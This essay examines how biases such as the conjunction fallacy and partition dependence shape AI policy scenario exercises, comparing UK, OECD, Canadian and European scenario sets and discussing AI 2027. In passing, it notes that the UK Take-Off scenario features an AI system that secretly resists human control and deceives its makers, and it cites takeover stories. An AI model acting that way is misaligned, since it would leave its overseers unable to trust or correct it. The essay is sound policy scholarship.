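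These motives can look like errors of judgement. Wright and Goodwin suggest that people who would rather not act may come to deny that the event could happen. Outsiders then find it hard to tell whether an official thinks a break is unlikely or finds it inconvenient. One test is to ask officials privately, before the workshop, how likely they think a break is. If they give it a 5 per cent chance and then leave it out of the published set, better training in probability won't change much.

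Some organizations can also have an incentive to include sudden breaks. A security agency might gain a larger budget from a frightening scenario, and an AI company might attract investors by predicting a sudden leap. In most ministries, though, the people who choose the scenarios also have to defend the policies that such scenarios would call into question.

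## How vivid stories inflate dramatic futures

If the ministry's workshop keeps the fast, concentrated future among its scenarios, officials will encounter it as a story, with a fictional company, a series of events and perhaps a short film. Such stories can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. This effect is the best evidence against the claim that AI exercises give too little weight to fast, concentrated futures.

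### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely to come true. The prediction that AI will advance quickly and one company will control it can't be more probable than the prediction that AI will advance quickly, because the first can come true only if the second does. People who judge the more detailed prediction to be more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

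Tversky and Kahneman looked for this fallacy among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. This group gave an average of 0.47 per cent, when its estimate should have been lower than the first group's.

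Neither group saw the other's question, so the forecasters' answers may be defensible. Perhaps the mention of Poland alerted the second group to a likely trigger that the first had overlooked, in which case 0.47 per cent could be the better estimate. Similarly, a story about AI that raises an official's estimate may make it more accurate by describing a possibility the official had failed to imagine.

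Missing information doesn't explain every case. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 students whether a man in a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The students saw both statements, and 58 per cent chose the second. How the question is asked makes a good deal of difference to how often people make this error. When other students estimated percentages for the same survey, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25 per cent did so when they had to say how many of 100 men fell into each group.

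*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) suggested that people often judge an outcome's probability by how easily they can imagine events leading to it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment that fits this idea. Before the 1976 American presidential election, students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, imagining a good or bad season for a college football team changed students' predictions about whether it would be invited to a major bowl game, but not their predictions of its season record.

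People also find ordinary events easier to imagine than exceptional ones. Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about a man who dies in a car accident and asked how his family would complete the thought "If only...". When the story said he had taken an unusual route home, 33 students changed the route. When it said he had taken his usual route but left work early, only 8 did. The students undid the accident by restoring what was normal, and rarely by adding something exceptional. A sudden break in AI progress is exceptional, so officials may struggle to imagine one on their own and judge it too unlikely, but they may judge it too likely once somebody supplies the missing steps.

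### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler brought such findings together in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, and a description gathers more support when it spells out specific possibilities. The judged probability of description A against its alternative B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an official judges the probability of an outcome by dividing the support they find for it by the total support they find for it and its alternative. They find 1 unit of support for "AI will outpace legislation by 2036" and 4 units for "it will not", so the judged probability is 1/5, or 20 per cent. The facilitator then rewords the first description as "AI will outpace legislation through a new training method, through AI that does AI research, or in some other way". If the official finds 0.7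 units for each part, the total is 2.1 and the probability rises to 2.1/6.1, or 34 per cent, without any new evidence. If the facilitator had instead kept the original wording and listed reasons why AI might not outpace legislation, raising the 4 units to 7, the probability would have fallen to 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes.

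| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The patient could have only one of these fates, so the total should have been 100 per cent. People don't seem to overrate every outcome they judge. When medical students judged either the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it, the two averages added up to 99 per cent. The total exceeded 100 per cent only when the doctors compared one specific outcome with several unnamed ones.

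People give a future extra weight because it is on the list of scenarios, a bias called partition dependence. Support theory implies that they give it still more weight when someone describes it in detail.

### A story in eight steps

Suppose the ministry's story of the fast, concentrated future runs like this:

1. By 2029, AI runs most of the research at one leading company.
2. That research speeds up several times over.
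3. The company's next system is far better than anything its rivals have.
4. The company keeps the system for its own use.
5. No rival steals or copies it.
6. The government doesn't intervene.
7. The company uses its profits to buy most of the world's new AI chips.
8. It is still in control in 2036.

If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Readers probably won't notice the probability falling with each step. Kahneman and Tversky thought, from informal observation, that a story's plausibility depended much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. A reader who judged this story that way would put its probability close to 80 per cent. For the story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of nearly 92 per cent.

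However, 17 per cent is the probability of this story alone, and the same kind of future could come about in other ways. The company could sell access to its system and still become dominant, or two firms could become dominant together. The evidence in the ministry's example supported 32 per cent for the fast, concentrated future as a whole, so the eight-step story would account for about half of that. An official who believes 80 per cent has badly overestimated the chance of that future, but one who multiplies the steps and stops at 17 per cent has put it too low.

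Sceptics can also get the multiplication wrong by forgetting that each probability depends on the earlier steps. The chance that the government fails to act might be only 40 per cent in general, but 80 per cent if the company has kept its system secret and ministers don't know what it can do. Using the 40 per cent figure would halve the estimated probability of the whole story, to about 8 per cent.

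### Experiments with readers of scenarios

Planners present several scenarios partly to stop people from trusting any one of them too much. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, tested whether that works. Their 186 participants read no scenarios, one or two about how some quantity might change, then forecast it for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

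Paul Schoemaker's 1993 experiment seems to show the opposite. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), MBA students forecast strategic issues of their own choice, such as market share, and widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. The experiment had no control group, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek's, and the students knew more about their subjects than people forecasting the murder rate in Chicago or the world's population.

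The two results may not conflict. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence from uncertainty. They found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty, but that a second scenario did not reduce their confidence. A person who widens a forecast from "2 to 4 million" to "1 to 6 million" can reasonably feel surer of it, because the wider range is more likely to contain the true value.

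Contrast between scenarios also distorts forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports an experiment in which people made forecasts based on one scenario, and some of them had also seen a second, opposite one. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original scenario and were more confident about them. The second scenario should have made no difference, since each describes a separate possible world. An official who reads the fast quadrant next to the slow one may therefore picture faster progress than the text describes. This could partly offset a group's tendency to define its "fast" pole too mildly.

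### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock put some of the experts through scenario exercises in the same research programme that compared them with simple statistical models. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up. When the experts answered that simple question, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When they then judged a branching set of more specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

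Tetlock's "foxes", the experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, were usually the better forecasters, but here they did worst, with an average total of 2.09. According to Econlib (2006), the error was greatest among foxes who specialised in the subject. The "hedgehogs", who held to one big theory, made smaller errors because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 did not fix the problem, and the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'. An invented example shows how this can happen. An expert starts with 0.8 for Canada staying together and 0.2 for a break-up. After working through many ways the country could split, the expert gives 0.85 and 0.73. Dividing both by their sum, 1.58, gives about 0.54 and 0.46. The total is 1 again, but the probability of a break-up has more than doubled because most of the new detail was about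 a break-up.

The probability totals above 1 are errors whatever happened afterwards. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because the exercises covered only two subjects, Canada and the Japanese economy. According to Econlib, the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. If Canada had broken up, they would have looked farsighted. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. The experts also had to assign a probability to every branch, which few scenario workshops require.

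### Workshops with working planners

Phadnis and colleagues studied workshops much more like the ministry's. They ran three day-long sessions at American transport agencies, using scenarios built on the usual two axes. Experts from freight companies, public agencies and other organisations considered which roads, rail lines, ports and other infrastructure the region would need over the next 30 years. Within each type of organisation, the organisers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario. Each group read its scenario in advance, watched a film about it, discussed it and voted on the investments. After lunch the groups compared all the scenarios.

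The experts filled in the same questionnaire before and after the exercise. At a state transport department, 55 per cent of 343 judgements changed, as did nearly 70 per cent of 285 at an ocean port. But average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814, and the spread of confidence at the transport department did not change significantly.

Those percentages look more dramatic than they are. A judgement counted as changed whether an expert switched between yes and no or only felt a little more or less sure. The port's questionnaire would pick up more small shifts because it had seven levels of confidence, while the transport department's had four. The workshops also had no control group, because the agencies were using them for real planning decisions. People who answer the same questions twice a few days apart often change some answers, and nobody knows how many of these experts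 would have done so without a scenario.

The direction of the changes is more informative. After the morning session at the port, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about investments that suited an expert's assigned scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in the assigned scenario, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Random changes of mind would not produce that pattern. However, Phadnis and colleagues used each group's votes to decide which investments suited its scenario. The experts had debated those votes before they answered the questionnaire, so some may have been following their colleagues rather than the story.

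Experts at the port were less likely to change judgements they had been certain of at the start. After the morning session, they changed 37 per cent of these, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements. One morning with a scenario of fast AI progress may not change the minds of many officials who are already sure that progress will be slow.

The workshops also didn't measure how likely the experts thought their scenario was. An official who spends a morning in the fast, concentrated future may then favour tougher competition law without thinking that future any likelier. In the third workshop, at a federal agency, the share of recommendations to commit to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65 to 50 per cent after experts had seen all the scenarios. That is a sensible response to an uncertain future, and experts could respond that way without changing how likely they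 thought any scenario was.

### AI 2027 and its readers

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is probably the best-known detailed story of an AI take-off. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research, and then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. Whether or not its predictions for specific dates came true, the story has a clear causal chain and dramatic turning points, which Kahneman and Tversky's work suggests make a scenario persuasive to readers.

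*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that each added detail can make a futurist's prediction sound more plausible while making it less probable. But detail also lets a critic object to a particular step of *AI 2027*, such as how much faster AI makes research, which isn't possible with the bare statement that AI may soon advance very quickly. Readers who had never thought about AI automating AI research may also have good reason to raise their estimates once they understand the mechanism.

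Public reactions to *AI 2027* can't show how much of its influence is justified, because people who already expected fast progress were probably more likely to read and recommend it. A fair test would give some people *AI 2027*, others an equally detailed story in which progress stalls, and a third group a plain list of the evidence behind both. If readers of each story rated its ending as much more likely than readers of the list did, the difference would be due to the story's detail.

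### When a rehearsal becomes evidence

AI companies also work with such stories. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an October 2026 Axios report that companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. The companies thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that shut down financial services, internet access or even power and water, and they expected it within 6 to 12 months. They were also hurrying to brief members of Congress.

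Lawson has seen this before in cybersecurity, where government bodies, broadcasters and vendors have produced similar stories since the 1990s. In one, a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson thinks the news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, reasoning that if such serious people are worried enough to rehearse for a catastrophe, everyone else should worry too. Lawson adds that companies can use these exercises as sophisticated marketing, aimed in this case at Congress.

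Officials can make the same circular argument by counting one worry several times. Suppose an official gives a catastrophic AI cyberattack a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The official then hears about a company's rehearsal, reads a news story about it and attends a briefing by the same company. If the official treats each of the three as doubling the odds, the odds rise to 8 to 19, or about 30 per cent. But all three come from one company's judgement, and counting that judgement once would raise the odds only to 2 to 19, or just under 10 per cent.

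The rehearsal should still count as some evidence. AI companies know what their unreleased models can do, so outsiders may learn something from their decision to spend time on an exercise. The Iranian example is also a single case. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important but objects to how people use the stories.

Fiction can also change an official's mind for the better. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, before it aired in 1983, and wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views on nuclear war. He is unlikely to have learned anything from the film that military briefings had left out, but it may have led him to take a familiar danger as seriously as it deserved.

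### Which futures gain

Describing a future in detail tends to make it seem more likely, so the effect on fast and lopsided outcomes depends on which futures the organisers choose to detail. Redelmeier and colleagues showed how easily such judgements can shift when they asked 59 doctors at Stanford to estimate the probability of possible diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. When the list named only gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, plus "none of the above", the doctors put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31 per cent. When the list named three more diagnoses, they put it at 16 per cent.

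A ministry that fears one gripping take-off story will sway its officials too much can write several equally detailed stories of slower progress. But a ministry that already has three detailed accounts of gradual change and only a paragraph about a take-off biases its officials toward expecting gradual change. Wright and Goodwin also report the concern that stories built from participants' existing view of the world will strengthen that view, so officials who write four scenarios about familiar economic changes may become more confident that nothing stranger will happen.

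Storytelling probably favours fast outcomes over slow ones that leave one party dominant. Kahneman and Tversky expected, though they had not tested it, that people would overrate outcomes with dramatic turning points and underrate those produced by slow, incremental change. For example, a company that buys up its rivals over twenty years makes a dull story. They also expected people to underrate outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. One firm might come to dominate AI by any of dozens of independent routes. An official who read a story about each route separately could reasonably dismiss every one as unlikely, even though their small chances add up.

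## Which fast and lopsided futures AI policy exercises include

A detailed scenario can sway officials only if someone writes it, and organisers usually choose which scenarios to write before anyone tests a policy. Published sets of AI scenarios differ considerably in which fast and lopsided futures they include.

### Five exercises compared

The UK Government Office for Science has produced two sets of AI scenarios. Officials put together the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The office published a rebuilt version in June 2026. The OECD used a two-by-two matrix in 2024 to discuss how the world should govern AI.

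The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, co-hosted a one-day workshop on AI and national security in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The last exercise, *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has five futures with two endings each.

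The table follows these rules:

- Entries come from each exercise's axes, scores and scenario summaries.
- Speed is an axis if the organisers deliberately varied how quickly or how far AI advances.
- A future is fast if it falls at the top of the organisers' own scale of AI progress.
- One actor has a decisive lead only if its rivals cannot catch up. Two or three dominant firms don't count, though the table notes them.
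- Likelihoods count only if the organisers gave numbers or a ranking.

| Exercise | Method | Scenarios | Speed an axis? | Fast futures | Decisive lead for one actor? | Likelihoods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Combinations of five uncertainties, then an expert vote | 5 | Yes | 2 | No, but big technology firms control access in three | No |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Revision of the 2023 set, with six uncertainties | 5 | Yes | 1 | No, but two US firms dominate one future and a US partnership leads in another | No, ruled out of scope |
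| OECD, 2024 | Two-by-two matrix | 4 | No | None by design | Not an axis | None in the matrix |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2025 workshop | Combinations of three variables | 5 | Yes | 3 | Yes, in one | No |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Combinations of nine yes-or-no parameters | 5, with 10 endings | Yes | 3 | A single dominant actor is one pole of an axis | No, considered and rejected |

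Nine of the 24 futures are fast, and every exercise except the OECD's matrix includes at least one. Control by a few firms or states is also common, but a single leader that nobody can catch is rare.

These five exercises are prominent ones, not a random sample, and all come from Western institutions. Exercises in China or India, or confidential ones anywhere, could look quite different. The five are also not independent of one another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did two of the people behind *AI 2027*. Two other advisers, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, contributed to both the Centre's futures and the UK's 2026 set. If these people share a blind spot, it could appear in several sets and look like a general human bias.

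None of the organisers gave probabilities, but some still judged likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a complete stall in AI progress unlikely, and human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely. They included the stall to mark the lower end of the range, and controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. In 2026, the Government Office for Science ruled estimates of likelihood out of scope, but one of its key findings is that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030.

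### How the UK cut 32 futures to five

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the first UK set. Officials listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They defined two extreme outcomes for each group, which gives 32 combinations. They then tested every outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts voted, and officials wrote up five futures that seemed diverse and interesting enough.

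The vote doesn't seem to have weeded out extreme futures here, though a vote like this easily could. Half of the 32 combinations have high capability, and a quarter have both high capability and access controlled mainly by big technology firms, so a random draw of five would contain, on average, 2.5 high-capability futures, including 1.25 with access controlled mainly by those firms. In the final set, three futures score 4 or 5 out of 5 for capability, and two of those also have the lowest possible score for open access.

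The comparison is rough because there are only five futures, officials added detail to the scores after the vote, and the test for coherence may have removed more slow combinations than fast ones. Still, it gives no sign that the experts avoided fast or concentrated futures. The criterion may have helped, since experts looking for diverse and interesting futures have less reason to drop an unusual one than experts looking for likely ones.

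Officials deliberately excluded largely benign futures from the 2023 scenarios. They left UK policy out of every scenario so that departments could test their own ideas, and most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action. Officials also developed the scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and they warned readers that they might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

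### How the rebuilt UK set lost a fast future

Officials rescored the uncertainties for the 2026 set. The table shows the capability and access scores on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher access score means more companies, countries and members of the public can develop or use the best systems.

| 2023 scenario | Capability / access | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability / access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 / 1 | Slow Burn | 1 / 3 |
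| AI "Wild West" | 3 / 5 | Open Frontier | 1 / 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 / 1 | Transformation Economy | 3 / 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 / 1 | Take-Off | 5 / 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 / 5 | Merged into Take-Off | – |
| – | – | Augmented Growth (new) | 3 / 3 |

Officials added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, AI brings an economic boom and most people keep their jobs. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, which officials merged into Take-Off because the two overlapped. The set now has two futures in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off.

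Fast progress thus went from two futures in five to one in five. That change alone could lead readers to think fast progress less likely, because of partition dependence. Two distinct possibilities also disappeared. Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability with the widest access, so anyone could download the best systems, and the new set has no fast future like that. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 4 for safety, whereas Take-Off, in which the leading system secretly resists human control, scores 1. The only fast future is now the one in which AI deceives its makers, so an official who finds such deception far-fetched may dismiss fast progress too, even though very capable AI that works as intended could still cause mass unemployment.

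The merger of the two fast futures could reflect bias or a deliberate choice. The office cited balance and overlap as its reasons, and five futures are easier to use than six. But it could have merged two slow futures instead. Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe what AI can do in almost the same words and differ in other ways, such as access and security. The two old fast futures differed at least as much, with access scores of 5 and 1 and safety scores of 1 and 4, so the same reasoning would justify keeping both. Officials may have found fast futures harder to tell apart. Or they may have cared mainly about AI escaping human control, which both old fast futures covered, in which case merging them was reasonable.

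How much this matters depends on what counts as fast. The office set its scale relative to AI in 2026, so a capability score of 3 is far from slow. In both futures with that score, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks and complete some projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Transformation Economy this happens from 2029 onwards, and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs by 2030. A ministry that needs three years to pass a law and staff a regulator could not keep up, so by that standard three of the five futures are fast.

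Departments can also choose which futures to use. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a given, so it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. It reasoned that the health service should plan for how it will use advanced AI rather than for whether such AI will exist. The office picked this one department as an example, so others may have done the opposite and set Take-Off aside.

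### A leader nobody can catch

In Take-Off, the leading American AI companies have merged into a partnership with the US government. The partnership controls the most advanced systems and directs millions of AI workers, which keep extending its lead. Britain and its closest allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. But China is close behind, and the two countries are in an arms race.

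These details are hard to reconcile. If the American lead keeps growing, China should be falling behind. In the same story, even a small lead in capability leaves a rival defenceless against cyberattack, so a country a few months behind has in effect already lost, and the arms race should be nearly over.

The assumption that rivals stay close goes back to the first set of scenarios. In 2023 officials separated uncertainties, which they varied between scenarios, from more certain trends, which they assumed in all of them. One such trend was that a few AI companies would remain at or near the frontier and would quickly catch up if somebody else got ahead. This excluded a runaway leader before officials combined the uncertainties into scenarios.

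In 2026 the possibility reappeared outside the scenarios, in the office's suggestion that departments also test their plans against shocks. In one example, the big technology companies fall behind and do not catch up. The office describes shocks as events of low probability and high impact, so it classes a lasting lead as improbable, even though it gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. A department that uses only the five scenarios will never consider such a lead.

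Anchoring is one possible explanation. The office's review of the evidence emphasises how close competitors are today, with open models matching the best closed ones after about three months. Someone who starts from a gap of three months may find it hard to imagine one of three years. The office also had a deliberate reason to keep China close, because it made the AI race a main theme of Take-Off and a race needs at least two competitors.

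Diplomacy seems a weak explanation. A British government might hesitate to publish a story in which its main ally dominates the world, but officials were willing to publish Take-Off, in which the United States keeps its best systems from its allies and Britain has lost much of its global influence. They would probably have accepted a larger American lead too.

The Canadian exercise suggests that this omission matters, because the two futures call for different policies. In a scenario called Hypercompetition, two or more companies or governments control a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in most or all kinds of thinking. The main danger is war, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that the rivals cooperate. In Hyperpower, one company or government develops superintelligence first, uses its AI to build better AI, and sabotages everyone else's projects. The main danger is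 permanent tyranny. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even an established democracy could restrain whoever controlled such a system, and suggest placing it under a body that includes rival military powers. A British official who has read only Take-Off has little reason to consider how to restrain a single controller.

A consistency check can remove a lopsided future by accident, as happened in an exercise by the Centre for Future Generations. Its team began with nine yes-or-no parameters, which allow 512 combinations, and looked for pairs and triplets that could not occur together. One parameter was a clear front-runner, meaning a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors. Another was a narrow American lead, meaning that the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The team ruled out combinations with both but no international agreement on AI safety.

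That makes sense if the front-runner is American, but read literally, the rule excludes a runaway Chinese leader. A Chinese developer two years ahead of everyone would be a clear front-runner, yet the best American developer would be less than a year ahead of China. The team probably assumed that an American company would stay in front, which was a natural assumption in 2024. Cass-Beggs and da Mota avoided the problem by listing versions of Hyperpower in which the leader is American, Chinese, from another country or an international organisation.

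The Centre also left a decisive strategic advantage, meaning AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence, out of its nine parameters. The team said a separate parameter would add little because superintelligence would probably lead to such an advantage anyway. It still wrote a take-off scenario that included superintelligence. A possibility missing from the list of uncertainties can still appear in the scenarios, so anyone checking for gaps has to look at both.

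### Concentration without a take-off

The Canadian workshop has a different gap because it used few moderate scenarios. Its organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three options for the number of leading developers (many, two or one), which gives 30 combinations. They chose mainly extreme ones, saying these were more challenging and "typically more neglected". In three of the five scenarios, AI reaches superintelligence by 2030.

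In both of the slower scenarios, many companies in many countries develop AI. The set has no future in which progress is gradual and one company still ends up with most of the gains. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to underrate outcomes that come about through slow change, and the organisers may have done so. But the organisers' selection rule is enough to explain the gap, because under it a future counts as extreme mainly when progress is faster. A gradual monopoly ranks low under that rule however much harm it does. The mandate also helps explain the gap, since a workshop for security officials has good reason to focus on war and tyranny and leave competition policy to others.

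Other organisers did write such a future. In the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI, progress is steady and five American companies come to dominate. In one ending they quietly divide up the world market. When the three that still operate in the European Union threaten to leave, Europe has no good substitute for their products. The UK's Transformation Economy is similar, with two American companies holding unprecedented market share while much of the profit leaves Britain. Both stories are lopsided, though neither has a single winner or depends on a sudden leap in AI. Organisations that worry about depending on foreign technology, at least, seem to find slow concentration interesting enough to write about.

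### A matrix without speed

The OECD's matrix arranges four futures by how much priority the global governance system gives to two goals: safety and responsibility on one axis, and inclusion and access on the other. In the ideal future, the system achieves both goals. In the two second-best futures, it pursues one at the expense of the other, and in the worst, it achieves neither.

Both axes describe what governments and institutions do, so the outcome in all four futures depends on which priorities they chose, not on whether they had time to carry them out. This makes the matrix useful for comparing goals, but much less useful for exploring what happens if AI advances before anyone can act on them.

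The OECD's matrix covers lopsided outcomes a little better. A future with little inclusion could mean that a few actors keep most of the gains, or that most rich countries prosper while poor ones do not. The OECD also discusses competitive markets and shifts in global power in every scenario, but a ministry can't use the matrix to compare a world with one dominant power to an otherwise similar world with ten.

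The mandate explains much of this. The OECD chose its axes to reflect the main strands of the global policy debate, which included safety and access. Diplomacy may also have played a part, since member governments can agree more easily that safety and inclusion are desirable than on who might win an AI race. But neither reason explains why speed is also missing from the themes that run through all the scenarios, which are sustainable development, the environment, productivity, work, social cohesion, competition and power. Adding the pace of AI progress would have been easy and uncontroversial, so a narrow frame is a plausible explanation for the omission.

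It may not have lasted, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota's list of other AI scenario studies includes a February 2026 OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The matrix is only one of the OECD's products, so anyone who judged the OECD by it alone could easily exaggerate what the organisation ignores.

### Sudden breaks

The reviews of climate and energy scenarios found few sudden breaks, but AI scenario sets have several. In the UK's 2026 set, AI share prices fall sharply in 2028 in both slower futures, and in Open Frontier a conflict in East Asia disrupts chip supplies. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race, China invades Taiwan.

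Most of these breaks would hurt AI companies or threaten peace, and similar events have happened before. The exercises give less space to sudden jumps in what AI can do. The UK's 2026 set mentions surprise breakthroughs in Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, but only in short outlooks to 2040, after the main stories end. The Centre considered a parameter called discontinuous take-off, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of the final nine because it judged that the main effect would be to make misaligned AI more likely. But a month would also be too short for a government to pass an emergency law, whether or not the AI did what its makers wanted.

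### Exercises built around extreme outcomes

Some exercises, such as *AI 2027*, contain only extreme outcomes. Daniel Kokotajlo had already written a single detailed timeline of advanced AI, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* is another story from early 2025. AI companies' rehearsals for the day after a catastrophe also cover only extreme outcomes.

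In these exercises, fast futures make up three of the five scenarios in a workshop on national security, one or two of the five in sets for a whole government, and none of the four in a matrix about the goals of global governance. That pattern fits differences in mandate better than it fits a strong, uniform bias against imagining fast or lopsided outcomes, which should make fast futures scarce whoever runs the exercise.

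Particular groups may still be biased. Most people who write take-off stories already expected fast progress, and they may be as reluctant to imagine a long slowdown as a trade official is to imagine a take-off. Five exercises are also too few to separate the effect of the mandate from the effect of who took part. Security officials were given extreme futures to consider, and they might have proposed milder ones themselves. Cass-Beggs and da Mota based their scenarios on a background paper that participants received before the workshop, so participants' own biases had little chance to shape them.

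The extreme scenarios may also influence a ministry less than their fame suggests. British officials are supposed to use the Government Office for Science's scenarios as a common starting point across departments. *AI 2027* has no such role, so a fast future missing from the official set could be well known to the public and still play no part in a department's plans.

### Records that could separate bias from choice

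Published scenarios show what organisers left out but usually not why. Working records would often explain the omissions, and the Centre for Future Generations has published some that do. It chose to drop futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse. The team says this was because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such futures were unlikely.

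Suppose the ministry from the earlier examples publishes five futures, and none of them has a runaway leader. Several records could explain why:

- **The terms of reference.** If the minister asked only about jobs and skills, the mandate probably ruled the future out.
- **The compatibility table.** If participants removed it as inconsistent, their notes should say which two outcomes clashed. An outsider can then check the logic, as with the rule that excluded a Chinese front-runner.
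- **The shortlist and the votes.** If the future reached the shortlist and lost, it matters whether voters called it implausible, redundant or too complicated.
- **Successive drafts, with comments.** Diplomatic caution would leave a trace, such as a story that named a dominant country until the foreign ministry reviewed it.
- **Private estimates from before the workshop.** If officials gave a runaway leader a 10 per cent chance and still left it out, they did not overlook it. If they gave it 0.1 per cent, somebody should ask what evidence they had.

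Organisers' written reasons can be excuses, so it helps to check whether they applied the same reason everywhere, which readers can do without confidential papers. The Government Office for Science merged two fast futures because they overlapped, but kept two slow ones separate although their accounts of AI capability are nearly identical. A record of a proposal to merge the slow pair, and of the arguments against it, would let readers judge whether the office treated the two pairs alike.

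The votes also matter because chance can produce a lopsided selection. Suppose the ministry has a shortlist of 13 futures, six of them fast, and picks five by lottery. Of the 1,287 possible sets of five, 21 contain no fast future and 210 contain exactly one. Even without bias, the ministry has an 18 per cent chance (231 ÷ 1,287) of picking at most one fast future. The chance that five ministries with similar shortlists would all do so by coincidence is about 1 in 5,000, provided that they did not all consult the same experts.

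## How AI forecasts and scenarios compare with events

If the ministry leaves a runaway leader out of its five futures, its working records may show why, but not whether that future should have been included. One way to judge is to check how accurate dated, numerical forecasts about AI have been. This test is indirect because scenario writers seldom give numbers, but workshops draw on much the same professions as forecasting surveys. If AI experts have regularly underestimated AI in surveys, they have probably done so in workshops too.

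### What one history can show

Suppose the ministry gave fast progress a 10 per cent chance and a cybersecurity agency gave it 40 per cent. If progress turns out fast, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better judge should favour the agency by 80 to 20, because it gave that outcome four times the ministry's probability. If progress turns out slow, they should favour the ministry, but only by 60 to 40, because its probability for that outcome was 1.5 times the agency's (90 per cent against 60 per cent). Neither result proves anybody wrong, since an event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

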